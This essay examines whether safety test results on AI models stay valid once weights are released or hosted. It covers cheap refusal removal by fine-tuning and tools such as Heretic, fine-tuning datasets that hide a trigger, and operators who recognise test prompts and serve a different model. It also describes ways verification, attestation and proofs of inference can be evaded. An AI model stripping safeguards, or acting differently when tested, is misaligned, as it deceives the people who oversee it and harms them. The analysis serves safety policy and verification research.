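| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 2026 | Chip rental for both projects, mistakes included | $650 | *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model* |
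| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 2026 | Running the model | $18 an hour | *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model* |

The Kimi figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. The former trader got the model to answer without permanently changing its weights, so the project produced no altered file that others could download and use. None of the figures includes the value of anyone's time.

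### Where "minutes and a few dollars" holds

Volkov's timings support an estimate of minutes for models of up to 70 billion weights, and the $9 that Burzyński and colleagues spent supports an estimate of a few dollars for models of up to about 120 billion. Both estimates are for a successful attempt by someone who already knew what to do. An attempt is successful if the model rarely refuses afterward. Automated software has made prior knowledge much less important for smaller models. For a model with a trillion weights, a fairer estimate is a few hundred dollars and some weeks of a technically capable person's spare time, though this rests on a single case and will probably fall as coding assistants improve.

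A few hundred dollars is still very little compared with what a company or criminal group would pay to run the model afterwards. If cost protects the largest released models at all, most of the protection comes from the price of the hardware.

The phrase also applies to only one kind of safeguard. An external filter costs nothing to leave out. Removing dangerous material from the training data is another safeguard, which the Financial Times notes OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models. Spending $9 makes gpt-oss-120b more likely to answer, but does not teach it the missing material. That would take suitable data and further training, and none of the prices in the table includes them.

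## The argument that only custody gives assurance

The ease of removing safeguards would matter less if a verifier could notice the removal and test the model again. Some people argue that release makes this impossible, so a verifier can rely on a test result only while the weights are in custody. Custody means controlling every copy of the weights so that no one can change or copy them undetected. A company may have custody of a model it keeps on well-guarded servers, but it loses custody once anyone can download the weights.

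### Five premises and two conclusions

The argument starts from five premises:

1. The verified property, such as refusing dangerous requests, is a behaviour stored in the weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can change that behaviour cheaply.
3. The verifier cannot see the change.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. A shelf life presumes a period without change.

From these points, people conclude that the results of a refusal test stop being valid as soon as the weights are released. They then conclude more broadly that assurance depends only on who holds the weights.

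The premise about stored behaviour fits a test of refusals better than some other findings. For example, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse before judging how dangerous it was, so their result already accounts for a good deal of tampering.

The premise about how easily refusals can be removed determines how soon a verified model could be changed. If removal took experts a year, the verifier could rely on its result for most of that year, whoever held the weights. For small and medium-sized models, removal takes minutes and a few dollars, so the verifier could rely on its result for almost no time.

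A verifier that could recall weights could withdraw any altered copy it found, even if the changes were made quickly, but recall is impossible once the weights are released.

The premise about shelf life could mean that change must be impossible during the period, or only that the verifier must have good reason to think nobody will change the weights in that time. The looser standard is more sensible. Under the strict one, no test result would have a shelf life anywhere, since somebody might break into even the best-guarded server. But the looser standard makes the first conclusion harder to reach, because the fact that any holder could change the weights does not show that one of them will. When a popular model is released publicly, one of its thousands of holders probably will. That is much less likely when a developer has shared a model with a few people it knows.

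The second conclusion has a different weakness. It needs a sixth premise, that custody prevents unseen changes. The five premises describe what happens outside custody, so at most they show that custody is necessary for verification, not that it is sufficient. An employee with access to a guarded server might secretly fine-tune the model.

If control that allows unseen changes does not count as custody, then custody rules out such changes by definition. But the verifier would still have to find out whether a particular company has custody in this strict sense, and a locked server room is not enough to show that.

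The word "only" is also too strong. OpenAI had full control of GPT-4o's weights, but its tests still missed the model's sycophancy. A more defensible version of the second conclusion is that a verifier can keep relying on a sound test for as long as there is good evidence that nobody has changed or copied the weights.

### Why a verifier would miss the change

Toh and Jain note that people can alter a downloaded copy and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. An outside verifier usually knows less than the developer.

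Researchers who are fairly hopeful about verification provide the best support for the premise that the verifier cannot see the change. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, either taps that intercept data passing between chips or sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

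All of this applies to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues set the limit there partly because checking smaller projects could intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Checking smaller projects would also take more precise methods, because verification often relies on random samples and approximations, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. For instance, a verifier might be able to confirm that 90% of a model's training data follows a rule, but not that all of it does.

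Removing safeguards takes far less computation than this limit. A thousand chips running for two months perform about 1.4 million chip-hours. Volkov removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes on one chip, roughly one two-millionth of that total. The former trader who got past the refusals of Kimi K2.5 spent $650, which buys about 180 chip-hours at $18 an hour for five chips, or one eight-thousandth of the total.

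Baker and colleagues also explain why the methods closest to ready are unlikely to be reliable at this scale. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could miss a small deployment because so few people need to know about it, and the deployment could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. Chip features and network taps might still work, but Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around both until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

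A verifier could instead test the AI products that companies offer to the public. This would miss every private use, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test and use a different model to answer it. Even if the operator were honest, a failed test would be hard to interpret, because someone might have removed the safeguards or they might never have been adequate.

The premise is weaker for copies that people share or use openly. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a variant to its original model and for marking weights so that modified copies remain identifiable. Other researchers propose a searchable atlas of models in public repositories. A verifier with these tools could find altered copies on public sites and test them. A company that served a stripped model to millions of customers might also need enough chips to come within Baker and colleagues' limit. None of this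 would reveal a copy that someone modifies and uses at home. That is a serious gap for refusals, and Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that a leading model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

### Keeping the weights where a verifier can watch them

If verifiers cannot follow copies around the world, they could instead try to control where copies can run. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only chips with the right built-in features can decrypt them. Every usable copy would then sit on a chip that could report what it was doing, and the verifier might know of all the model's uses, including small ones. This depends on secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Disabling it would have to be impossible or at least leave traces an inspector could find.

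Scher and Thiergart discuss the same idea but worry that the chips doing the decryption may not be secure enough. They prefer to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a small number of data centres, and to monitor these closely. A monitoring body would then know everywhere the model was running. Developers might adopt much of the necessary security anyway, to protect their property from theft.

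International verification requires more than ordinary security, because the country that operates the data centre may be the one breaking the agreement. The security therefore has to withstand insiders, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might collaborate on it. In 2024 they rated the proposal moderately feasible, with one to five years of development still needed. They also advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that governments have less reason to keep inspectors out.

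Scher and Thiergart mention two other ways to keep track of a model's use. In the more speculative one, most of the computation could happen anywhere, but one small part, such as a single layer of the model, would run only in a monitored centre, so no one could use the model without the centre's involvement. The scheme would fail if outsiders could reproduce the missing part. The other way is to place nearly all the world's AI chips under an authority that can restrict what they run. Scher and Thiergart think this second approach is probably infeasible for any model that runs on consumer hardware, as many released models already do, or can after compression.

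All of these proposals have to be in place before anyone publishes the weights.

### What a matching hash proves

Hashes may seem able to replace custody, since they reveal any change to a file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a related tool called a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string that a developer can hand over without revealing the data it was made from. If the developer later discloses the data to a trusted testing facility, the facility can confirm that the data match the commitment.

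A hash of a weights file can serve the same purpose, and a match with the verified snapshot's hash is equally strong evidence wherever the file came from.

But a matching hash verifies only one file at one moment. It does not show that the file will be the same tomorrow or that there are no other copies, and no number of matching hashes can rule out an altered copy. An operator could also report the right hash and run a different file, so Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware in the relevant data centres and then monitor it continuously.

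Scher and Thiergart describe a more flexible record, a secure audit trail that logs each change to a model. It could show that one model was made from another with only a few changes, which would help where developers keep adjusting a model between outside testing and sale. It would work only for people who agree to keep the log. Volkov removed one model's refusals with five minutes of fine-tuning, so a short list of changes would not prove that a model still refuses harmful requests.

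### The same weights in different hands

Suppose a verifier tests a model and then finds two copies with the matching hash, one on a sealed and monitored server and the other on a public download site. The two files are identical, so they refuse the same requests today. The verifier also has evidence about how the copy on the server will behave tomorrow, because the monitoring would reveal a change. The public file may also stay unchanged for years, but that doesn't affect what people do with it after they download it. The argument for custody explains this difference well, since nothing in the files could account for it.

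The case also shows that the argument goes too far. The hospital that checks and guards its own copy has good assurance without custody as defined above, because it doesn't need to control the other copies.

Suppose that a thief copies the weights from the sealed server and leaves no trace. The original is still in place, its hash still matches, and the company's customers still get the tested model. The verifier has every reason to think, wrongly, that the weights are in custody. Its conclusion about the company's service is still true, but it is now wrong about what anyone in the world can get the model to do.

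The phrase "who holds the weights" can therefore mean either the people who actually hold them or the people known to hold them. Under the first meaning, a verifier can lose its assurance without knowing it, while under the second its assurance can be well founded and still mistaken. A verifier can act only on what it knows, so in practice it relies on evidence of custody, and the quality of that evidence matters as much as how securely the weights are stored.

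A loan is a harder case. Suppose a developer lends the weights to a university laboratory where 20 people have access, under a contract that forbids them to pass the model on. Tse and colleagues place this kind of researcher-only access between fully closed and fully open release. Custody has ended under the strict definition. Any of the 20 could change or copy the weights without being detected, and if the university later deletes its files, it cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

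Yet the loan differs from publication because far fewer people hold the weights. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, 10,000 holders who each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of publishing a stripped copy gave a half-life of seven days. With 20 such holders, the half-life is about nine and a half years. The university's staff are also easier to identify, question and sue than anonymous downloaders, which should lower the daily chance further. These advantages would still be lost if one dishonest member of staff published a stripped copy.

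So weights outside custody can remain unlikely to change for a time, if the holders are few and known. The first conclusion holds for popular public releases, but not for every arrangement short of complete control. The loan also shows that custody is a matter of degree, which the second conclusion leaves out.

### Seals and continuity of knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors have long measured the material and then installed seals and cameras. If these show that nobody has touched the material since, the inspectors have less to measure again on later visits.

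In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA (2022) defines a seal as a "tamper indicating device" that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can get at the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. Some seals are single-use and carry unique markings. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that constantly monitors a loop of cable and logs each opening. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container, since a thief may find it easier to cut through the container than to tamper with the seal.

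Seals and cameras maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Bean, Blair and Pickett, in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, define this as information about an item that is "uninterrupted and authentic" and good enough for the IAEA to conclude that nobody is diverting the material. While continuity lasts, inspectors can still rely on an old measurement. A broken seal interrupts continuity, however recent the measurement. Seals also break by accident, so a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anything is missing, and inspectors verify the material again to find out.

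Nuclear inspection therefore mainly fits the custody argument, in which assurance lapses rather than decays, but the timing of inspections also matters. The IAEA sets how often it inspects partly by estimating how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Bean and colleagues borrow a rule from signal processing that sampling must be at least twice as fast as the fastest change one wants to detect. By that rule, if diverting some reactor fuel would take twelve months, inspectors should check it at least every six months.

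If removing a model's refusals takes 45 minutes, the same rule would require a verifier to check every copy at least every 22 minutes. If removal takes five minutes, the checks would have to come at least every two and a half minutes. Automatic checks inside a monitored data centre could easily run that often, since, as Bean and colleagues note, an electronic seal may need to test itself every millisecond. But the verifier cannot check copies on strangers' computers at all.

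Bean and colleagues also describe how confidence changes between inspections. It is highest just after a measurement, declines as time passes, and drops suddenly when a device fails. Below some level, the inspectors have to verify the material afresh. To combine several methods, Bean and colleagues take a weighted average:

overall confidence = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each C is the confidence that one method provides, and each w is that method's weight. If a seal and a camera have equal weight, and the camera provides 90% confidence but the seal is broken and provides none, the overall confidence is 45%. Under the IAEA practice that Bean and colleagues wanted to change, inspectors lost continuity altogether if either device in a paired system failed.

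The choice between a graded and an all-or-nothing rule matters when one device out of several fails, but not when a developer publishes a model. On publication, the server's seals, cameras and access logs all stop providing evidence about the model's copies at the same moment, so every C is zero and so is the average. The verifier can still estimate how likely people are to strip the model, but without evidence from monitoring.

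Iran is a current example of lost continuity. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reports that the IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge over the country's enriched uranium, while Tehran says war made inspections impossible. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran had still not let the agency back into those sites. An event ended the inspectors' continuity of knowledge, and they need access to restore it.

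### Material can be measured again, but copies cannot be counted

If inspectors return to the Iranian sites, they can measure the uranium they find and compare it with their last records. This can reveal diversion because any uranium moved elsewhere is missing from the original site. A state that has diverted some must hide the shortfall, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. Copying a weights file, however, leaves the original intact, so a verifier can test it again and get a perfect result without learning whether copies exist elsewhere, or how many.

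Quantity also matters less for weights than for nuclear material. The IAEA organises its work around the amount of material from which someone might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium, so a loss of a few grams is tolerable. One copy of a model's weights is enough to make any number of others. Nuclear inspection can end when a state has used up the material or diluted it beyond recovery, whereas running a model does not use up its weights.

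Baker and colleagues give a related reason for building their system around chips: stored data and algorithms take up much less space than computing equipment, so they are harder to account for. A compressed model with a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) nevertheless recommends borrowing from nuclear practice. It calls for international oversight of computing power, with routine logs modelled on the accounts that states keep of nuclear material, and closer scrutiny of anomalies. Such logs could help a verifier follow the copies that cooperating organisations declare. They could not reveal an undeclared copy in the way that a nuclear account can reveal missing plutonium, because every declared copy would still be accounted for.

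The same paper objects to ending the publication of weights, a policy that people often base on the custody argument. It argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. This objection affects how governments should respond to the five premises, but it doesn't refute any of them, because they concern what a verifier can know about models that are already public. If closing access led more people to trade stolen or secretly developed models, verifiers might know less about the models in use, even if they knew more about the official ones.

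The nearest nuclear parallel to a possible leak of weights is a full underground store for spent fuel. Bean and colleagues explain that once the operators have backfilled such a store, nobody can measure the fuel again or check the seals on the buried containers. Inspectors must watch the entrance and use seismic instruments to detect undeclared digging. If that monitoring failed for a month, they could not reopen the containers to check that nothing was missing. A verifier who finds a gap in a data centre's monitoring faces a similar problem, because no later inspection of the original weights can show whether someone copied them during the gap.

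## Whether custody is enough

A developer that never publishes its weights can still serve a model that no longer matches its test results. Customers can pay to have the model retrained, and the developer can change it without telling anyone. Somebody can also steal a copy of the weights. People who argue that only custody gives assurance are assuming that a verifier would notice such changes or a theft.

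### Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads sample questions and answers, the company trains a model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet. The weights stay on the company's computers throughout. *Antibody* (2026) describes the provider as having full control of the training, with an attacker able to influence it only through the uploaded data.

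Early fine-tuning services let users undo a model's refusal training very cheaply. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The institute concluded that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Newer models were no better protected in February 2025. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested a version of DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every prompt in a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers also scored how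 specific and convincing any harmful answers were. The highest score before fine-tuning was 6%, for Gemini. After fine-tuning, all four models scored above 80% and rarely refused.

By this measure, it made no difference who held the weights. But the companies behind the three hosted models could have added a simple filter on the models' answers, and Murphy and colleagues thought this would have stopped their attacks on those models.

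These results are a problem for the custody argument because the companies still held every copy and made every change themselves, on a customer's instructions. A verifier who tested only the standard version of GPT-4o would have learned little about what a paying customer could get from it. The verifier would have had to test the fine-tuning service too, for instance by submitting harmful training data and examining the resulting model.

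Providers do run some checks. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each customised model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure cloud service, stops the job if it finds content above a set level of severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

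A careful attacker may get past such checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a training dataset can look completely innocent, and that the resulting model can behave well under testing and act dangerously only when given a trigger that the attacker knows. Screening the data and testing the model could then both miss the attack, though filters on the model's answers might still catch the misuse.

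The biggest change since 2025 is that customers can fine-tune fewer models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a timetable for ending the company's self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The timetable includes no reason for the decision, which may be unrelated to safety. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

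Anthropic has never let customers do much fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the option for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, and described Amazon's Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Google has allowed more. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute listed Gemini 2.5 Pro both as Google's leading model and as one that customers could fine-tune. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that the service was still running in 2026. However, in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, one customer complained that the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could be tuned only with permission.

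### When the developer changes the model

A developer can also change a model for everyone at once. This is often desirable, such as when the developer updates its filters to stop new jailbreaks. But a verifier's result describes the system on the day of the test, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are still using that system.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how well the public could check this at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each company, they tried to trace the latest published safety evaluation to the model customers were using. The evaluation had to name one exact version that was still available and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. They also looked for any way to confirm that an answer came from the version named.

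They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies. The companies test their models, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. At every company, customers had to take the provider's word for which model had answered them.

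OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but paying developers request versions with dates in their names, such as the one from 7 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell which dated version produced the published results. OpenAI plans to withdraw the August version on 11 December 2026, after which most outsiders will be unable to test it.

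Even more can change behind a name that stays the same. DeepSeek offered "deepseek-chat" continuously from May 2024, and over 19 months the name referred to ten successive documented releases. DeepSeek announced those changes in its release notes, where anyone could follow them. Only two of the nine companies flagged safety-relevant changes in their notes.

Outsiders could try to detect changes by testing the models, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or that they could use to block it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

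One person assigned the audit's scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. Both worked only from public documents and ordinary customer access, and an inspector with a right to enter the data centre could learn far more. The audit therefore shows that custody currently gives the public very little assurance, but not how much it could give a verifier with better access.

### What a model's name refers to

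Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety finding consists of two claims, that a certain system passed a test and that people who later use the same name will reach that system. They call a finding "bound" if the name keeps leading to the same system for as long as people rely on the finding, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound finding may be true of the system that was tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one in use.

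They use "system" to mean the weights together with the standing instructions, filters, software and chips, all of which can affect an answer. A hash of the weights would not detect a change to any of the other parts.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested how steady the service behind a model name is by tracking the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to its answers. This label is supposed to identify the set-up that produced an answer. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37, for a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, to 223, for GPT-4.1. No fingerprint accounted for as much as a fifth of any name's answers.

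This does not mean that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times, because a request may have gone to a different type of chip or a newer release of the serving software. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the label covers. The experiment does show that the label is useless for tying a test result to a system, even when the model's name includes a date. OpenAI now marks the label as deprecated.

Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can therefore later find the exact version it tested, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it lists.

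### Hardware that reports what it is running

A customer could stop relying on the provider's word if the chip itself gave evidence of what it was running. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how this would work, using the trusted execution environments that Scher and Thiergart proposed for computing hashes:

1. The verifier tests a model and records the hash of its weights and settings.
2. The provider loads the model into the protected area of the chip. Before answering any requests, the chip measures what the provider has loaded.
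3. The chip issues a signed report that ties this measurement to a signing key inside the protected area.
4. The system signs every answer with that key. Anyone who receives an answer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the verifier's record.

This is called attestation. If the provider changed the weights, the filters or any other measured part, the report would no longer match. The customer never needs to see the weights, so the provider keeps its trade secrets.

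The method depends on the provider setting up the hardware honestly. It does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, including the keys, so a government verifying a rival's models would want to inspect the chips or have a say in how they are made. It also covers only answers with a valid signature. A company could run an attested model for inspectors and an unattested one for a favoured customer who never asks for signatures.

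For now, the main obstacle to serving models commercially in this way is that it requires suitable chips, a lot of engineering, and a system for issuing and managing keys, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI.

Their alternative needs no help from the provider. An outsider sends a model a set of test prompts, keeps a statistical profile of the answers, and later checks whether new answers match that profile. This can reveal ordinary updates, but a provider that recognises the test prompts can adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did.

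### Proving that an answer came from the tested weights

A customer can also use cryptography to check an answer without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider sends the answer with a mathematical proof that it used the promised weights. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model.

The difficulty has been the time it takes to make the proof. An earlier system called zkLLM needed more than six minutes to prove one run of Llama 2-7B, a small model by current standards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts this to milliseconds by checking a random sample of the computation instead of all of it.

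A neural network calculates in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the output of unit j, each a_i is the output of a unit that feeds into it, w_ij is the weight on their connection, and φ is the fixed function. Anyone who knows the weights and the inputs can check a unit's output with simple arithmetic.

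Before the service starts, the verifier receives a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like the one Harack and colleagues describe. For each request, the provider sends its answer and a second commitment, which covers the output of every unit in the calculation. After receiving these, the verifier chooses a random path from one unit in the final layer back to the input. The provider reveals the weights and outputs along that path, and the verifier checks each step against both commitments.

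A provider that secretly ran another model would have committed to that model's outputs, which wouldn't fit the promised weights. Anchuri and colleagues check whole paths because two related models often differ little in early layers and much more in late ones, so a check on one random unit could easily miss the difference.

The table compares the two methods on Llama 2-7B. zkLLM's developers reported its proof size, and Anchuri and colleagues measured its times on their own machine.

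| | zkLLM | Anchuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's main computing time | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.4 milliseconds |
| What a successful check shows | Every step was correct | The provider did not use a substantially different model |

The new method is about 67,000 times faster for the provider, but its guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues tested it by comparing Meta's chat version of Llama 2-7B with its base model, and found measurable differences on the paths they sampled. They also tried to forge the intermediate numbers so that a false calculation would pass, and failed in about 3.5 million path checks. The first result is encouraging for refusal tests, because the two versions differ through fine-tuning. But a few minutes of training to remove refusals might change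 the weights less than Meta's chat training did, making the change harder to distinguish from the small rounding differences the verifier must tolerate.

The method also does not rule out a provider that cheats at only a few points in the calculation. If the widest layer has N units and the provider has tampered with one of them, a single random path has at most a 1/N chance of finding it. For a layer of 4,096 units, the verifier would need about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance of catching the provider, and each extra path makes the proof larger. Frequent checks of many answers, with a heavy penalty for being caught, might still deter a commercial provider.

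Each proof also reveals some of the weights. A company that keeps its weights secret would want to hide them with further cryptography, which Anchuri and colleagues leave for future work. The largest model they tested had 7 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K2.5.

### Theft

Attestation and proofs can show that an answer came from the tested model, but not that the provider has the only copy.

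The likelihood of theft depends on who wants the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. The first is meant to stop amateurs, and the second professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand routine operations by leading state agencies, and the fifth those agencies' top-priority operations.

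A company at the third level might offer good assurance to a customer worried about criminals, but little to a government worried about a rival's intelligence service. Asking only whether weights are "in custody" misses this difference. The Future of Life Institute's comparison describes the leading models of five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as having "protected" weights. In context, this seems to mean only that the developers have not released them. The term does not indicate which of RAND's attackers the companies could keep out.

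The risk of theft also makes a verifier's confidence in custody decay. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals a model's weights without leaving a trace. The probability that nobody has done so is 98% after one year and about 90% after five. A security inspection can lower the risk for the following year, but it cannot restore the confidence already lost.

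### Sharing a model without handing it over

Some proposals would let people run a model on their own machines without giving them usable weights. Casper and colleagues discuss these as possible steps toward a full release. During these steps, a developer could watch how people use the model.

One option is to encrypt the weights and lock them to approved chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest for verification. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run it. But every user would need an approved chip, which most computers people own today lack. Casper and colleagues expect the infrastructure to be hard to build and maintain as models and hardware change, and think the approach would suit niche uses at best.

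Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, would avoid the need for special chips. The developer would publish an encrypted model that only the developer could encrypt inputs for, so users would have to send each request through the developer before running it. But existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many.

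A developer can also split the model and keep some layers on its own server, much as Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping one in a monitored data centre. But a language model writes its answers one piece of a word at a time, and each piece requires another exchange between user and server. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 pieces would take 25 seconds longer than on one machine.

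Users may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. In research on small models, attackers have easily rebuilt small hidden portions. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how much harder this gets as the model or its hidden share grows. Keeping more layers on the server may make the model harder to copy, but the developer must then pay for more of the computation, which removes much of the reason for splitting the model.

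Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, needs no new technology. One of the stages before publication can be a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer may not want to block harmful training data at that stage, because the purpose is to see what people will do once they have the weights.

Few developers report using staged deployment. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports of popular open models from 2025 and several image and video generators, though some developers may have done it without saying so. A developer can reverse every stage except the last, which ends custody. The earlier stages therefore help a developer decide whether to publish, but they do not make the verifier's result last any longer after publication.

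### How often custody needs checking

Custody is a matter of degree because the number of holders can vary, as the university loan showed. It is also a matter of degree when one company holds every copy, because a verifier's evidence can be strong for one risk and weak for another. That evidence covers questions such as who can pay for fine-tuning, which version the provider is serving and which attackers its security would stop. It also goes out of date, so the verifier needs to recheck custody from time to time.

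Abraham and Bucknall propose a full new evaluation when a model gains a dangerous ability or its refusals change significantly, and an update to the published documents when its answers drift past a set limit. A provider that changed a filter, a standing instruction or another part of the system would have to disclose the change within a fixed period. They admit that a provider might tune its model to answer the verifier's standard questions consistently while its other behavior changed, so the verifier should vary the questions and keep some of them secret.

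With working attestation, a verifier could check the model's identity continuously and run its expensive safety tests only when the model changed. Without it, regular testing is the best available substitute. Fine-tuning services need separate attention because fine-tuning can remove refusals from a customer's version while leaving the standard version unchanged.

Imperfect custody is still valuable because the holder can act on what these checks find. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can hold back an answer while it runs further checks and can cut off individual users in serious cases.

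## Whether cost still separates casual from determined modifiers

A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer who misuses it, but nobody can cut off a person running downloaded weights, so after release the main restraint on removing safeguards is the effort required. Some people who think a test result decays rather than lapses rely on this restraint. They distinguish casual modifiers, who will remove safeguards only if it is nearly effortless, from determined modifiers, who will put money, time and skill into it. On this view, a test of refusals still shows what most people will get from a released model, even if a determined minority can get more.

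The two groups overlap. NPR describes someone on a cybercrime forum who asked how to get round a model's safeguards in order to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, a free program that automates the removal. The first user had a criminal purpose but didn't know how to proceed, and a single reply gave them a way to do it.

### Why small obstacles might be enough

Most people seem to run models as released. The Irish Times reported that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that models modified with the tool had been downloaded 13 million times in total since its release in 2025. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million downloads a month, so it reaches about that total in four months.

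Evidence from outside AI suggests that a small obstacle can stop many people even when it is easy to get round. In 1998 the UK limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack, though anyone could still visit several shops. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol*, estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were about 43% lower over the following 11 years than they would have been without the limit.

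Businesses have a further reason to leave safeguards alone. A hospital or a bank is easy to identify and has assets, and it would have to explain in court why it chose a model that helps with any request. This pressure comes from general law and reputation more than from the model's licence. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model. Where a licence does forbid some uses, the developer can rarely enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

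Hardware is the last obstacle. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, which take up about 160 gigabytes even at four bits each. Few home computers have that much memory.

Supporters of this view can therefore accept Casper and colleagues' conclusion that defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", while adding that a defence can be onerous enough to stop most people without stopping everyone. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is not yet clear that developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier, since even an attack that takes thousands of training steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars.

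How much harm an obstacle prevents also depends on who would cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and an obstacle stops the 990 who are casual. If all 1,000 would do equal harm, the obstacle prevents 99% of it. If each of the ten determined people would do a thousand times as much harm as a casual one, it prevents about 9%. Phishing and faked sexual images are closer to the first case, because many amateurs can each do some damage, while biological weapons are closer to the second.

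However, someone who would never spend a weekend retraining a model could still become dangerous after downloading one that has already been modified. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that some modified models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful encouragement. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social connections.

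### The first modifier does the work for everyone else

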